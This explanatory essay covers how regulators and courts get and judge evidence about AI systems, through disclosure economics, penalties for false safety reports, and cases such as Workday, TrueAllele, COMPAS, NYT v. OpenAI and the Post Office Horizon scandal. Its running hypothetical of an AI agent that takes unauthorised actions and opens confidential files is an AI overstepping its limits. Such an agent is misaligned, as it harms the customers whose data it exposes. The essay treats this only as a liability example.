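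Grossman thought a warranty could sometimes replace an explanation. A buyer who cannot judge how well a car was built can still see whether it breaks down, and a seller can promise to pay if it does. Similarly, a developer that claims fewer than 1 unauthorised action in 10,000 tasks could promise customers $1,000 for each one. Over a million tasks, the promise would cost it at most $100,000 if the claim is true and $1 million if the real rate is 1 in 1,000. A developer that refuses to make that promise gives the regulator a reason to doubt the claim. In Grossman's model, even a poor-quality monopolist ends up offering full compensation, because buyers would take anything less as a sign of poor quality. Full compensation removes the buyers' risk even though they never learn the quality.

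Polinsky and Shavell reach a related conclusion about strict liability, under which a firm pays for harm whether or not it was at fault. Firms then have no reason to conceal a risk, and mandatory and voluntary disclosure lead to the same result. However, warranties and strict liability both work only if people can recognise the harm and trace it to the product, and if the developer can pay for it, so neither is much use against a harm large enough to bankrupt the company. Grossman was surprised that sellers did not offer warranties more often, and noted that burglar alarm companies, for example, do not usually sell theft insurance.

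### Paying two sides to look

A forum can also get evidence from people who want opposite decisions. In 1999 the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole argued for using such advocates. They asked how to motivate people to search for evidence when the forum cannot see how hard they try and can base their reward only on its decision.

In a hypothetical case, one investigator can search for evidence for relaxing the rules on AI agents, for evidence for tightening them, or for both. Each search independently has a 60% chance of success. If both succeed, the findings cancel out and the regulator leaves the rules alone, as it does if both fail. The investigator earns a bonus only if the rules change. One search gives a 60% chance of the bonus, while two give a 48% chance, because exactly one of them must succeed. The investigator is therefore better off without the second search, even if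 it costs nothing. If the success rate were below 50%, a second search would raise the chance of a bonus, but by less than the first did.

Two opposing advocates avoid this problem because the developer's side gains only from looser rules and its critic only from tighter ones. Each therefore has a reason to search for evidence and to expose what the other has left out. The forum compares what they present and does not have to find either of them impartial.

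Hearing from both sides fails when one side lacks the means to investigate. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an AI agent has a serious hidden flaw. A critic with full access and a good laboratory would find the flaw 80% of the time if it existed, so if that critic finds nothing, the regulator should lower its estimate to about 17%. A critic with no access and little money might find the flaw only 10% of the time, so its silence should lower the estimate only to about 47%. The hearing looks equally balanced in both cases, but a regulator that gives both critics' silence the same weight will approve many flawed agents. Inviting the poorer critic to speak does very little by itself, but the regulator could also pay for the critic's tests or order access to the system.

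When disclosure is costly, a regulator can end up worse informed with both a developer and a critic than with the developer alone, even if the two want opposite things (Kartik, Lee and Suen 2026, *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*). The paper models biased parties who hold separate pieces of evidence and can conceal them but not lie. If disclosing and concealing are both free, adding a second party doesn't change what the first reveals. If disclosure is costly, each party reveals less when the other reveals more. A developer with a middling result expects the regulator to judge it too harshly if it stays silent. But it also expects the critic's evidence to pull the regulator's view back, on average, towards what the developer believes is true. Silence therefore hurts the developer less when there is a critic, and it saves the cost of disclosing.

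The effect reverses when concealing information has a greater downside for the developer than disclosing it, for example because whistleblowers may reveal the concealment and a penalty may follow. The developer then stays silent only if silence makes the regulator think too well of it. Because it expects the critic's evidence to correct that impression, it gains less from silence and discloses more. Kartik and colleagues say their results qualify the usual case for adversarial procedures. They do not recommend a remedy, but in their model opponents bring out more of the truth when concealment has this downside, so a forum that relies on opponents has a reason to penalise concealment.

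### What a false report has to cost

In these models a developer can hide a result but cannot misstate it. Kartik and colleagues justify that assumption by supposing large penalties for anyone caught in a lie. Whether real penalties are large enough depends on a simple condition. If misreporting brings a developer a gain G, the chance of detection is q and the penalty is F, then misreporting pays unless

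q × F > G

Suppose a false safety report lets a company launch early and earn an extra $50 million, and there is a 10% chance that anyone will find out. For lying to be unprofitable on average, the fine must exceed $500 million, or $450 million if the regulator also takes back the $50 million. Without repayment, a 1% chance of detection would require a fine above $5 billion, which many companies could not pay. In 2015, US road-safety officials fined Honda $70 million for failing to report deaths and injuries. Without repayment, a fine of that size would be enough in this example only if the chance of detection were above 71%.

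The condition assumes that a developer deciding whether to tell the truth compares a fixed gain with a fixed penalty. Compensation paid to buyers can break this assumption. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who must pay damages if caught withholding an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often when damages are higher or detection is more likely. One likely reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset the seller says nothing about. A fine paid to the state should not have this effect.

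Expertise enters the condition through q. To punish a false report, the regulator must examine it, recognise that it is false and prove it. If the regulator examines half of all reports, recognises 40% of the false ones it examines and can prove half of those cases, q is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. If it then hires engineers who can recognise 80%, q doubles to 20% and the penalty needed falls from $500 million to $250 million. If nobody at the agency could recognise a false report, q would be zero and no penalty would deter one.

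An inexpert regulator may also punish honest developers by mistake. If it wrongly penalises them with probability e, honesty is the better choice only when (q − e) × F > G. With q at 10% and e at 6%, the penalty in the example would have to exceed $1.25 billion. A fine that large would also make every mistake more damaging, and developers might reasonably decide to tell the regulator as little as possible. If engineers could bring e down to 1%, the necessary penalty would fall to about $556 million, even if the regulator caught no more liars than before.

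## How courts obtain evidence about AI systems

Penalties for false reports deter only if someone can show that a report is false, and in a lawsuit that task falls mainly on the claimant. A US claimant can demand documents, data and testimony through discovery, but the complaint must first contain enough facts to make the claim plausible, and the defendant will usually ask the judge to dismiss it. If the claim survives, the claimant must show that each request is relevant and proportionate to the needs of the case. At both stages, the claimant must make specific statements about a system that the defendant controls.

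*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* follows several claimants through these stages. One, Derek Mobley, says that Workday's screening software rejected more than a hundred of his job applications because of his race, age and disability. He could not see how the software had assessed him, but one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024 the judge found the speed and pattern of the rejections suspicious enough to let his main claims proceed. Mobley would have had much less to put in the complaint if the software had held its rejections until office hours.

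Mobley had a harder time in discovery, where he asked for the data that Workday had used to check its tool for bias. Workday replied that no such data existed because the tool was an algorithm and not a model. His lawyers pointed to the company's own fact sheet, which mentioned statistical tests for bias, but the court accepted Workday's answer. Anyone who has the applicants' results can test an algorithm for bias, whether or not it is a model, and a judge who knew this might have asked more. Workday also claimed legal privilege for its internal audits. The records of who applied and who was rejected are on Workday's servers, but Workday said they belonged to the employers, and the employers told Mobley to ask Workday.

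### What the claimant lacks

*Barriers to Evidence* finds seven sources of asymmetry in cases like Mobley's:

| Source of asymmetry | What a claimant cannot do without it |
|---|---|
| Model | Try the system on chosen inputs |
| Data | Find out what the system learned from |
| Documentation | Learn which design choices the developer made |
| Logs | See how the system behaved with real users |
| Expertise | Ask for the right records and challenge technical statements |
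| Computing power | Run enough tests, or train a copy of the system |
| Infrastructure | Use the tools that make large tests practical |

A developer can refuse to hand over material because the claimant has not shown why it is necessary, but the claimant often cannot show this without the material. The paper calls the result the privatization of proof. It cites Alexander Reinert, who in 2011 described a similar circular problem at the complaint stage, and Samuel Issacharoff and Geoffrey Miller, who suggested making defendants disclose key facts before they can seek dismissal.

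Developers often argue that the claimant doesn't need the material. They may say that a general description of the method is enough, that their own studies already prove the system reliable, or that a person made the decision. In a 2024 case about a refused Canadian visa, the government described its Chinook software as a way of displaying applicants' files. The court accepted this and did not order the government to produce the Chinook spreadsheets, which officials deleted every day anyway. Patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth for refusing them care, and it similarly says that its nH Predict software only guided physicians. This argument has helped UnitedHealth less because its policy documents promised that clinical staff would decide, so the patients could claim that using the software in their place broke the contract.

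Companies and agencies also object to disclosure by citing trade secrets, users' privacy or the amount of work involved. Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud. In one of the lawsuits that followed, the agency proposed to produce its records by opening them screen by screen, printing each page and scanning the printout. Lawyers for other defendants said that a single database query would do. The judge could not settle the technical question without IT staff from both sides, but would not let the agency treat the most laborious method as the normal one. The claimants had found an expert on algorithms, but he never testified because they had not followed the rules for disclosing expert reports. The best evidence came from a review that no individual claimant could have carried out, in which the state's Auditor General examined more than 22,000 of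 the fraud findings and concluded that 93% did not involve fraud.

### The TrueAllele cases

Defendants have been asking courts for the source code of TrueAllele for more than fifteen years. The program, made by the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, analyses DNA samples that are too small or too mixed for traditional methods. It reports a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the sample fits the defendant with how well it fits an unrelated person. The ratio depends on assumptions that the programmers wrote into the code. It has no true value, so a laboratory cannot check it the way it can check a breathalyser against a blood test.

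In *Chubbs* (2015), a California appeal court overturned an order to give the defence the code for TrueAllele. The court saw no particular need for the code, because the defence expert's declaration showed that she understood the method, which patents and articles also described. But different programs can implement the same method, and an error may be in only one of them. The court also counted the expert's understanding against the defence, although she had to understand TrueAllele well enough to explain why she needed the code.

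In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey decided the other way. Police had arrested Pickett after a fatal shooting in Jersey City, and TrueAllele had linked him to a revolver and a ski mask. Cybergenetics offered to let a defence expert look at the code, but only under supervision, with handwritten notes and an automatic liability of $1 million if anyone mishandled the material. Mark Perlin, the company's co-founder and the prosecution's expert, estimated that reading all 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years. The court thought the company's terms ruled out a meaningful review. It ordered disclosure under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it.

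The evidence for TrueAllele came largely from people with a stake in it. Cybergenetics, crime laboratories or both had conducted all 36 validation studies, and Perlin was an author of six of the seven published in peer-reviewed journals. Eighteen courts had already refused to order disclosure. The Appellate Division found that they had relied largely on Perlin's testimony and the same studies, and that many had followed the first ruling without further scrutiny. Their agreement therefore added little independent support for refusing disclosure.

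A defendant in New Jersey has to show a particular need for the code to obtain it. The judge considers whether the request has a rational basis (including expert support), how specific it is, how to protect the company's property, and anything unusual about the case. Pickett could meet this test because his expert, Nathaniel Adams, had already examined the code of two similar programs, STRmix and FST.

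New York City's medical examiner had developed FST and used it in thousands of prosecutions. After a federal judge ordered disclosure, Adams found that the program dropped some tested locations on the genome from its calculation without any notice to the user. This was not in the published validation material, and the Appellate Division accepted that FST had overestimated the likelihood of guilt as a result. The city stopped using it. Programs of this type multiply the ratios from separate locations, so omitting some can change the result substantially. In a simplified example, if ten locations each favour the prosecution by 2 to 1 and two each favour the defence by 4 to 1, the combined ratio is 2^10 / 4^2, or 64. Without the last two locations, it is 1,024.

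STRmix is weaker evidence for reading code, because prosecutors argued, and the court conceded, that testing had found its errors first. STRmix (2021) objected that some of what Pickett's supporters had told the court about its program was incorrect, and Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021) reports that prosecutors asked the court to reconsider on similar grounds. But FST had also passed validation studies, and they had not exposed the hidden step. Reading the code can reveal a decision that affects samples other than the known ones used in tests.

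Orders like the one in *Pickett* are rare. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* counts 24 proceedings in which the parties disputed access to TrueAllele's code, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them. The rule for admitting expert evidence made little difference. State courts that ask whether a method is generally accepted refused in 12 of 13 cases, and state courts that also consider whether it can be tested refused in all three. The three successful requests are among the more recent, and in each the defence could point to errors that independent reviewers had found in comparable software. Those errors were known because an earlier court had ordered that software's code to be disclosed. The survey covers one program in criminal cases, so it does not give a refusal rate for AI evidence in general.

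### A warning instead of the method

In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges after a drive-by shooting. COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, rated him high-risk on all three of its scales, and the judge referred to the scores when sentencing him to six years. Loomis asked how the tool weighed the facts about him and whom it compared him with. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court held that he had no right to know. He could check the 21 facts about his criminal history that went into the tool and the scores that came out, and studies elsewhere had found it reasonably accurate. The court instead required every sentencing report that contains a COMPAS score to carry a written warning that the method is secret and that nobody has validated the tool on people in Wisconsin.

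The *Loomis* court treated correct inputs and general studies as enough, whereas the *Pickett* court required a chance to check that the program did what its maker claimed. A defendant who sees his inputs can correct a wrong conviction count, but he can't tell from his score whether the weights are sensible, or whether the study of New York offenders that the *Loomis* court relied on also holds for Wisconsin. The warning doesn't help the sentencing judge with this either, because it doesn't indicate how far to discount the score.

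A federal court dealt with secrecy differently in 2017, after Houston teachers challenged software that scored their performance. Their expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could, but still could not reproduce a score, because each score depended on data about all the other teachers. The court left the trade secret intact and said the proper remedy was to overturn the policy of using secret scores. The school district then agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify. A judge needs very little technical knowledge to overturn such a policy, but the remedy rests on constitutional duties that bind public bodies and not private companies.

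### The New York Times and OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had trained models on its articles without permission and that ChatGPT reproduced them. OpenAI would not hand over its training data, but it let lawyers for the Times and other newspapers search the data on computers that OpenAI controlled. In November 2024, after the lawyers had spent more than 150 hours searching, files disappeared and much of their work became unusable. The newspapers blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI blamed the way the lawyers had used the machines. They later agreed to search for the newspapers' web addresses and for six-word sequences that matched their articles, a method that can miss paraphrased articles.

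In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI, the defendant in a copyright case, to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The parties agreed to narrow that duty in September. Wang then ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million logs with users' identities removed. OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only conversations involving the claimants' work, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order for the whole sample on 5 January 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reported. According to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Wang considered users' privacy sufficiently protected because she had cut the number of logs from tens of billions, required de-identification and restricted how the parties could use them. She also thought that logs without any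 of the claimants' content could be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence.

The whole sample also matters because it lets the claimants estimate how common conversations containing newspaper text are. If OpenAI's search had produced 2,000 such conversations, the claimants could not have made that estimate without knowing what the other logs contained. A search for newspaper text would also miss some of what they were looking for. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* reports that the claimants' experts wanted to study how often ChatGPT invented material and attributed it to a newspaper. Reading 20 million logs at one minute each would take one person about 167 years of full-time work, so the claimants need people who can write programs to analyse them and defend the results in court.

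On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a further 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text. Logs from after the filter could make the copying look rarer than it had been. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that she also ordered OpenAI to produce parts of its president's journal, but put off deciding whether to penalise the company. At that point the parties were still in discovery, and no court had ruled on whether OpenAI had infringed the newspapers' copyright.

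Claimants can also miss evidence because they do not know it exists. In a similar copyright case, authors suing Meta learned of two internal databases only because a document they had received linked to them. The databases, which nobody had searched for the lawsuit, recorded Meta's approval of data from websites that the US government had named as piracy markets. The court ordered further searches in November 2025, after Meta had won its main argument, on fair use, that June.

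### A test for access disputes

*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* proposes a three-part test for judges deciding requests for evidence about AI systems. Suppose a company bought an AI agent because the developer promised that it would take unauthorised actions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. The agent opens confidential files, and the company sues for breach of that promise. The company asks for the logs of 100,000 tasks that the agent did for other customers, and for the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

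The judge first compares the evidence each side has. The inquiry ends if the company can already prove its claim, or could not prove it even with everything the developer holds. Here the request goes forward because the company knows of one incident, which is consistent with the promise, while the developer's logs could show the true rate of incidents.

Next, the judge compares the request with a baseline, which is the least access that would let the company reproduce the elements of its claim. In this case that might be permission to run 30,000 tests on the agent. The request passes if

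requested benefit / requested risk ≥ baseline benefit / baseline risk

The benefit is what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access some other way. The risk is the developer's possible loss multiplied by its probability. With invented figures, the comparison might look like this:

| Access | Benefit | Risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running 30,000 tests (baseline) | $300,000 | $100,000 | 3 |
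| Logs of 100,000 tasks, without customers' names | $400,000 | $80,000 | 5 |
| Model weights | $50 million | $100 million | 0.5 |

The company would get the logs but not the weights. The developer may then offer a substitute for handing over the logs, provided that it would prove the same thing and would not lower the ratio of benefit to risk. Searching the logs itself and reporting the number of failures would not qualify, because the company could not check what the developer had counted as unauthorised. But the developer could let the company's expert analyse the logs on a secure computer. If that cut the risk to $40,000 and left the benefit unchanged, the ratio would rise to 10. The developer promised fewer than 10 failures in 100,000 tasks, so an expert who found 60 would have strong evidence that it had broken its promise.

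The last step depends on the paper's claim that one kind of access can often replace another. If the developer had deleted the logs, the company might obtain much the same evidence from a working copy of the agent, good documentation and enough computing power to run its own tests. But a poor substitute can look just as reasonable. Workday told Mobley that he could analyse the data it had used to train part of its tool, but those data don't show whom the tool rejected, which is what he needs to know. A judge may need an adviser to recognise that the training data are a poor substitute.

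The test also requires figures that mostly come from the developer. If the developer put the risk of sharing the logs at $400,000 instead of $80,000, the ratio would drop to 1 and the request would fail. Measuring benefit by replacement cost is also odd, because material can be expensive to replace and still prove nothing. The paper's justification is that nobody can know in advance how likely the material is to prove the claim.

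Better access does not help if the evidence was never created. When Idaho used a formula to cut the care budgets of people with developmental disabilities, a court gave those people full access to the formula, but the state had never tested its accuracy. Under the three-part test, a claim fails at the first step if even the developer's records could not prove it.

### Moving the burden of proof

A legislature can change which side loses when evidence is missing, as the EU has done in its Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers are liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless, but the injured person normally still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

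Article 9 lets a claimant who has made a plausible case ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which addresses the expertise gap as well as the information gap. Under Article 10, if the defendant fails to disclose what the court ordered, the court presumes that the product was defective. Buyers in Grossman's model of the seller with a box of apples draw a similar inference when the seller does not disclose.

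Under Article 10, a court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and, even after disclosure, technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The defendant can rebut the presumption. The directive's recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity, and state that a claimant need not explain an AI system's characteristics to show that proof would be difficult.

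Member states must write these rules into national law by 9 December 2026. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so in a country that misses the deadline an injured person may have to rely on the old law. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they do not use solely for work, and the loss or corruption of data they do not use for work at all. The directive would not help the newspapers, a rejected job applicant or the company whose agent opened confidential files.

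The main objection to presumptions is that they will make blameless firms pay. Strict liability already makes careful firms pay for defective products, so the new risk is to firms whose products were sound or did not cause the harm. Suppose 100 people sue over AI medical devices, and each can show that a defect probably caused the injury but cannot prove it. In 60 cases the device was to blame. Without a presumption, all 100 lose, including the 60 who should have won. With one, each claimant wins unless the manufacturer can rebut it. If manufacturers rebut it in 30 of the 40 cases where the device was not to blame, ten firms pay wrongly. If they never rebut it, 40 firms pay wrongly. Both figures are lower than the 60 wrong results without a presumption, but only because the claimants were right more often than not. If courts accepted weaker evidence that a defect was likely, and the device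 was to blame in only 30 cases, up to 70 firms would pay wrongly so that 30 people could be compensated.

A developer that can't explain why its system acted as it did may be unable to rebut the presumption, even if the system was sound. This is hardest on small firms that can't afford extensive tests. But the developer chose to sell the system and could have tested it and kept its logs, whereas the patient could do neither. The presumption also gives developers a reason to produce this evidence. When a court accepts that no bias data exist and takes no further action, as in Mobley's case, the developer has a reason not to collect any.

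## How judges and juries weigh technical evidence

A jury can do little with a developer's logs until an expert explains them, and in a US federal court the judge first decides whether the jury may hear that expert. Many federal judges used to ask only whether specialists generally accepted the expert's method. In 1993 the Supreme Court told judges to assess the expert's reasoning themselves, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a case about whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects. Judges should consider whether the method can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it goes wrong, and whether specialists accept it. In 1999 the Court extended this duty to testimony from engineers and other technical witnesses, a group that includes most experts on AI.

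Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party calling an expert must convince the judge that each of the rule's requirements is more likely than not met. This standard has been explicit in the rule's text since December 2023.

Suppose the company whose AI agent opened confidential files takes the developer to trial. The developer's scientist wants to testify that the agent takes unauthorised actions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, because it took none in 3,000 tests. The judge checks that the scientist is qualified and that her testimony would help the jury with something it has to decide. Neither check needs much technical knowledge.

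Next, the testimony must rest on sufficient facts or data. By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure support an upper bound on the failure rate of only 1 in 1,000, so the judge should not let the scientist give the lower figure on this evidence. A judge who doesn't know the rule may think 3,000 tests are enough to support it.

The scientist's methods must also be reliable, which judges assess using the *Daubert* factors. Counting failures in a series of tests is an old and accepted method. Its error rate, which is easy to confuse with the agent's failure rate, is how often the scientist's procedure gives a wrong answer, for example because staff overlook an unauthorised action in the logs. If staff notice only 60% of such actions, the bound on the agent's failure rate rises from 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000, to 3/(0.6 × 3,000), or 1 in 600.

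Finally, the scientist must have applied the method reliably to the facts of the case. Even 30,000 good tests on office email would be weak evidence of how the agent behaves for a customer that uses it on medical records.

A judge can admit an expert's opinion without finding that it is right. The other side can then cross-examine the expert and call its own, and the jury decides whom to believe. Appeal courts overturn admissibility rulings only for an abuse of discretion, so two judges can reach opposite conclusions about the same method and both be upheld. Claimants whose experts never obtained the logs have the most trouble meeting the requirement of sufficient data. Claimants usually bear the burden of proof, so losing their expert often ends the case.

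Chief Justice William Rehnquist feared that *Daubert* would require judges to become amateur scientists. When the case returned to the appeals court, Judge Alex Kozinski complained that judges without scientific training now had to settle disputes between well-credentialed scientists in the scientists' own field. He gave considerable weight to whether the experts had done their research independently of the lawsuit, a question about their interests that a non-expert can answer.

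### How well judges and jurors do

Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state judges for *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001). The judges overwhelmingly supported their role in screening evidence, but only about 5% clearly understood falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to disproof, and only 4% clearly understood error rates. They did better on peer review and general acceptance, which depend on what other experts think. The survey may understate what judges can do in a hearing, because a judge who can't define an error rate in an interview might still understand one after two experts explain it.

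In an experiment by Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff (2000), Florida judges read about an expert's psychological study in a harassment case. For some judges the study was sound, and for others it had a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. The flaws made no significant difference to whether the judges would admit the study. In 2009 McAuliff, Kovera and Gabriel Nunez ran a similar experiment with 248 people eligible for jury service. The participants rated the study lower when the control group was missing, but they did not notice two other flaws, and none of the flaws affected their verdicts.

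Training judges helps up to a point. Michael Baye and Joshua Wright (2011) compared US antitrust decisions from 1996 to 2006 by judges who had taken a basic economics course with those by judges who had not. Parties were less likely to appeal the trained judges' decisions in simple cases, but training made no detectable difference in cases with complex economic evidence. Appeals are a rough measure of quality, since a party may appeal because a lot of money is at stake, and the judges who chose to take the course may already have differed from the others. A short course could plausibly teach a judge the rule of three, which estimates the highest plausible failure rate when a test finds no failures, but not how to tell whether an AI system's test tasks resemble the work a customer will give it.

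### Ways to borrow expertise

Courts usually get technical knowledge from experts hired by the parties, but Rule 706 also allows a judge to appoint one. Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging surveyed federal trial judges for the Federal Judicial Center, the judiciary's research and education agency, and reported in 1993 that about a fifth had ever appointed an expert, around half of them only once. Judges were reluctant to interfere with the parties' control of the evidence, and often realised too late that they needed help.

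A special master does part of the judge's work, such as supervising discovery or proposing findings. In a 2000 study, Willging and colleagues found that judges appointed special masters in about 2 of every 1,000 civil cases. Courts can also question the parties' experts together, a practice Australian lawyers call hot-tubbing. The experts usually meet beforehand to list what they agree on, then answer the same questions side by side.

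| Source of expertise | Who chooses | Who pays | How parties can challenge it | How often courts use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party experts | Each party | The party that hires them | Motion to exclude, cross-examination, rival expert | Routinely |
| Court-appointed expert | The judge, who may ask the parties for names | The parties, in shares set by the judge; public funds in criminal cases | Questioning before and at trial, rival experts | Rarely |
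| Special master | The judge, after hearing the parties | The parties, or a fund the court controls | Objections, which the judge normally decides afresh | Very rarely |
| Experts questioned together | Usually each party | Usually each party | Questions from the judge, the lawyers and each other | Often in some Australian courts, rarely in the US |

Cecil and Willging also found that the outcome of a case almost always matched the appointed expert's advice. The advice may have been good, but a judge who needed an expert probably lacked the knowledge to disagree with one. An appointed expert with a blind spot can therefore do more damage than a biased party expert whom a rival corrects. A neutral expert on frontier AI may also be hard to find.

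Appointing a special master can also make it unclear who is deciding the case. In 1997 a federal judge asked the law professor Lawrence Lessig to take evidence and propose findings in a dispute over whether Microsoft could require computer makers to accept its web browser with Windows. Microsoft objected, and an appeal court cancelled the appointment because the judge had handed over central questions in the case without the parties' consent.

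In the agent case, questioning both sides' experts together should quickly show whether they disagree about the arithmetic or about what counts as an unauthorised action. But it would not produce new tests, so if the logs themselves were in dispute, the judge would do better to appoint an engineer to rerun some of the tests and let both sides question that engineer about the results.

### Bazelon and Leventhal

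Judges also review decisions by regulators, which have their own experts and are usually entitled to some deference. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a maker of lead additives challenged the US Environmental Protection Agency's order to reduce lead in petrol. The federal appeal court in Washington upheld the order five to four. Judges David Bazelon and Harold Leventhal both voted to uphold it but disagreed about how a court should handle such a case.

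Bazelon thought that review of mathematical and scientific evidence by technically illiterate judges was dangerously unreliable. He wanted judges instead to make sure that the agency followed a process that exposed its reasoning to scientists and the public. Leventhal replied that the law also required judges to review the substance, even if it would be easier not to. He thought they had to learn enough of the technical background to tell whether the agency had acted rationally, but should leave the choice of policy to the agency.

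Suppose a regulator approves the AI agent because of the 3,000 clean tests, and a critic who had objected that this was too few sues. If the regulator had replied only that experienced staff designed the tests, a judge following Bazelon could send the decision back because the reply did not address the objection. But if nobody had raised the objection, the process might look sound. A judge following Leventhal could still find the error, but might also mistakenly overturn a good decision.

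Bazelon's approach depends on outsiders who can criticise the agency well. Independent scientists could measure lead in air and blood, but outsiders often cannot examine a frontier model this way, so a careful process is weaker evidence of a sound decision about AI. The Supreme Court also limited his approach in 1978, when it ruled in *Vermont Yankee* that courts generally cannot make agencies follow more procedures than the law requires. Judges can still overturn a decision that an agency has not adequately explained, but judging the explanation takes some of the background knowledge Leventhal wanted them to have. In 1983 the Court added that judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

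### The Post Office and Horizon

English courts have shown what can happen when judges and juries presume that a computer works. Prosecutors in England and Wales once had to show that a computer was operating properly before they could rely on its records. The Law Commission considered the requirement useless, and Parliament repealed it in 1999. Courts went back to presuming that a machine was in order unless evidence showed otherwise. The Post Office was then equipping its branches with Horizon, an accounting system supplied by a company that became part of Fujitsu. Over roughly the next 15 years, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office itself prosecuted most of them, and many were sub-postmasters, who ran branches under contract.

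Under the presumption, a court treats a system that usually works as though it probably worked in the case at hand. Suppose, with invented figures, that 12,000 branches each settle their accounts 50 times a year and the software wrongly shows a shortfall in one settlement out of every 10,000. It would be right 99.99% of the time and still produce 60 false shortfalls a year. If another 60 sub-postmasters a year had shortfalls because they stole money, half of those with shortfalls would be innocent. Prosecutors pick out the accounts that show shortfalls, and software errors are far more common among those than among accounts in general.

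Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, stood trial in 2010 for stealing about £74,000. Her expert, Charles McLachlan, suggested ways Horizon might have gone wrong but did not have the records to test them. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer who knew the system well, testified for the prosecution. The jury convicted Misra, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. In 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office concluded that Jenkins had failed to disclose bugs he knew about and had breached his duty to the court. Jenkins later told a public inquiry that he had not understood an expert witness's duties.

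A jury that judged the two experts by how well they answered each other would have been misled, because Fujitsu, the supplier, held records that the defence expert lacked. Jenkins knew the system best, but his employer had an interest in the system's reputation. If prosecutors had called an outside expert and given the error logs to both sides' experts, the jury would have had much less need to trust Fujitsu.

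When 555 sub-postmasters brought a group action against the Post Office, experts on both sides examined Fujitsu's log of known errors in the Horizon accounting system and prepared joint statements. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that the first version of Horizon was not "remotely robust", that bugs had caused shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. He reached these findings under ordinary rules of evidence, but the claimants had needed outside funding to bring the case, and most of their £57.75 million settlement went on legal and funding costs. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, including Seema Misra's, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

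The presumption remained in force after most of these convictions were overturned. Paul Marshall and colleagues, a group of lawyers and computer scientists, have proposed that a party relying on computer evidence should first disclose known errors and security audits. If the disclosure revealed a problem or was incomplete, that party would have to prove the system reliable. The Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on changing the law from January to April 2025. The ministry wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, without requiring prosecutors to prove the reliability of every text message and photograph.

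### Proposed Rule 707

US rules do not clearly cover a machine's conclusion that reaches the jury without an expert. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of facial recognition evidence from a witness who "pressed the button" but does not know how the system works. Rule 702 applies to experts, which this witness is not. According to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026), a party offering an AI-generated estimate of damages usually has to show only that the estimate is relevant and authentic.

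The committee, chaired by Judge Jesse Furman, proposed to close this gap with a new Rule 707. Machine output that would count as expert opinion if it came from a person would have to meet the same four requirements as an expert's testimony. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to seek comments on the proposal, with the Department of Justice opposed. Of the 59 written comments received by the deadline, three supported the rule as written, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

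Many objected to the phrase "machine-generated evidence". The Washington Legal Foundation, or WLF (2026), pointed out that it literally covers any computer printout. AAJ (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers' association, doubted that courts would apply the rule consistently to the evidence the committee had in mind. According to the National Law Review, the association worried that the rule would threaten evidence that courts now routinely admit, such as location data and surveillance footage. Others warned that poorer litigants could not afford the technical experts they would need. Some critics worried instead that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert.

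The Department of Justice argued that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the new rule addressed a speculative problem. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. In a survey that the committee discussed, only 15 of 931 federal judges reported a challenge to evidence as an AI-generated fake. That figure covers disputes over whether evidence is genuine, and the survey does not show how often parties openly offer AI output without an expert or how often that output is wrong.

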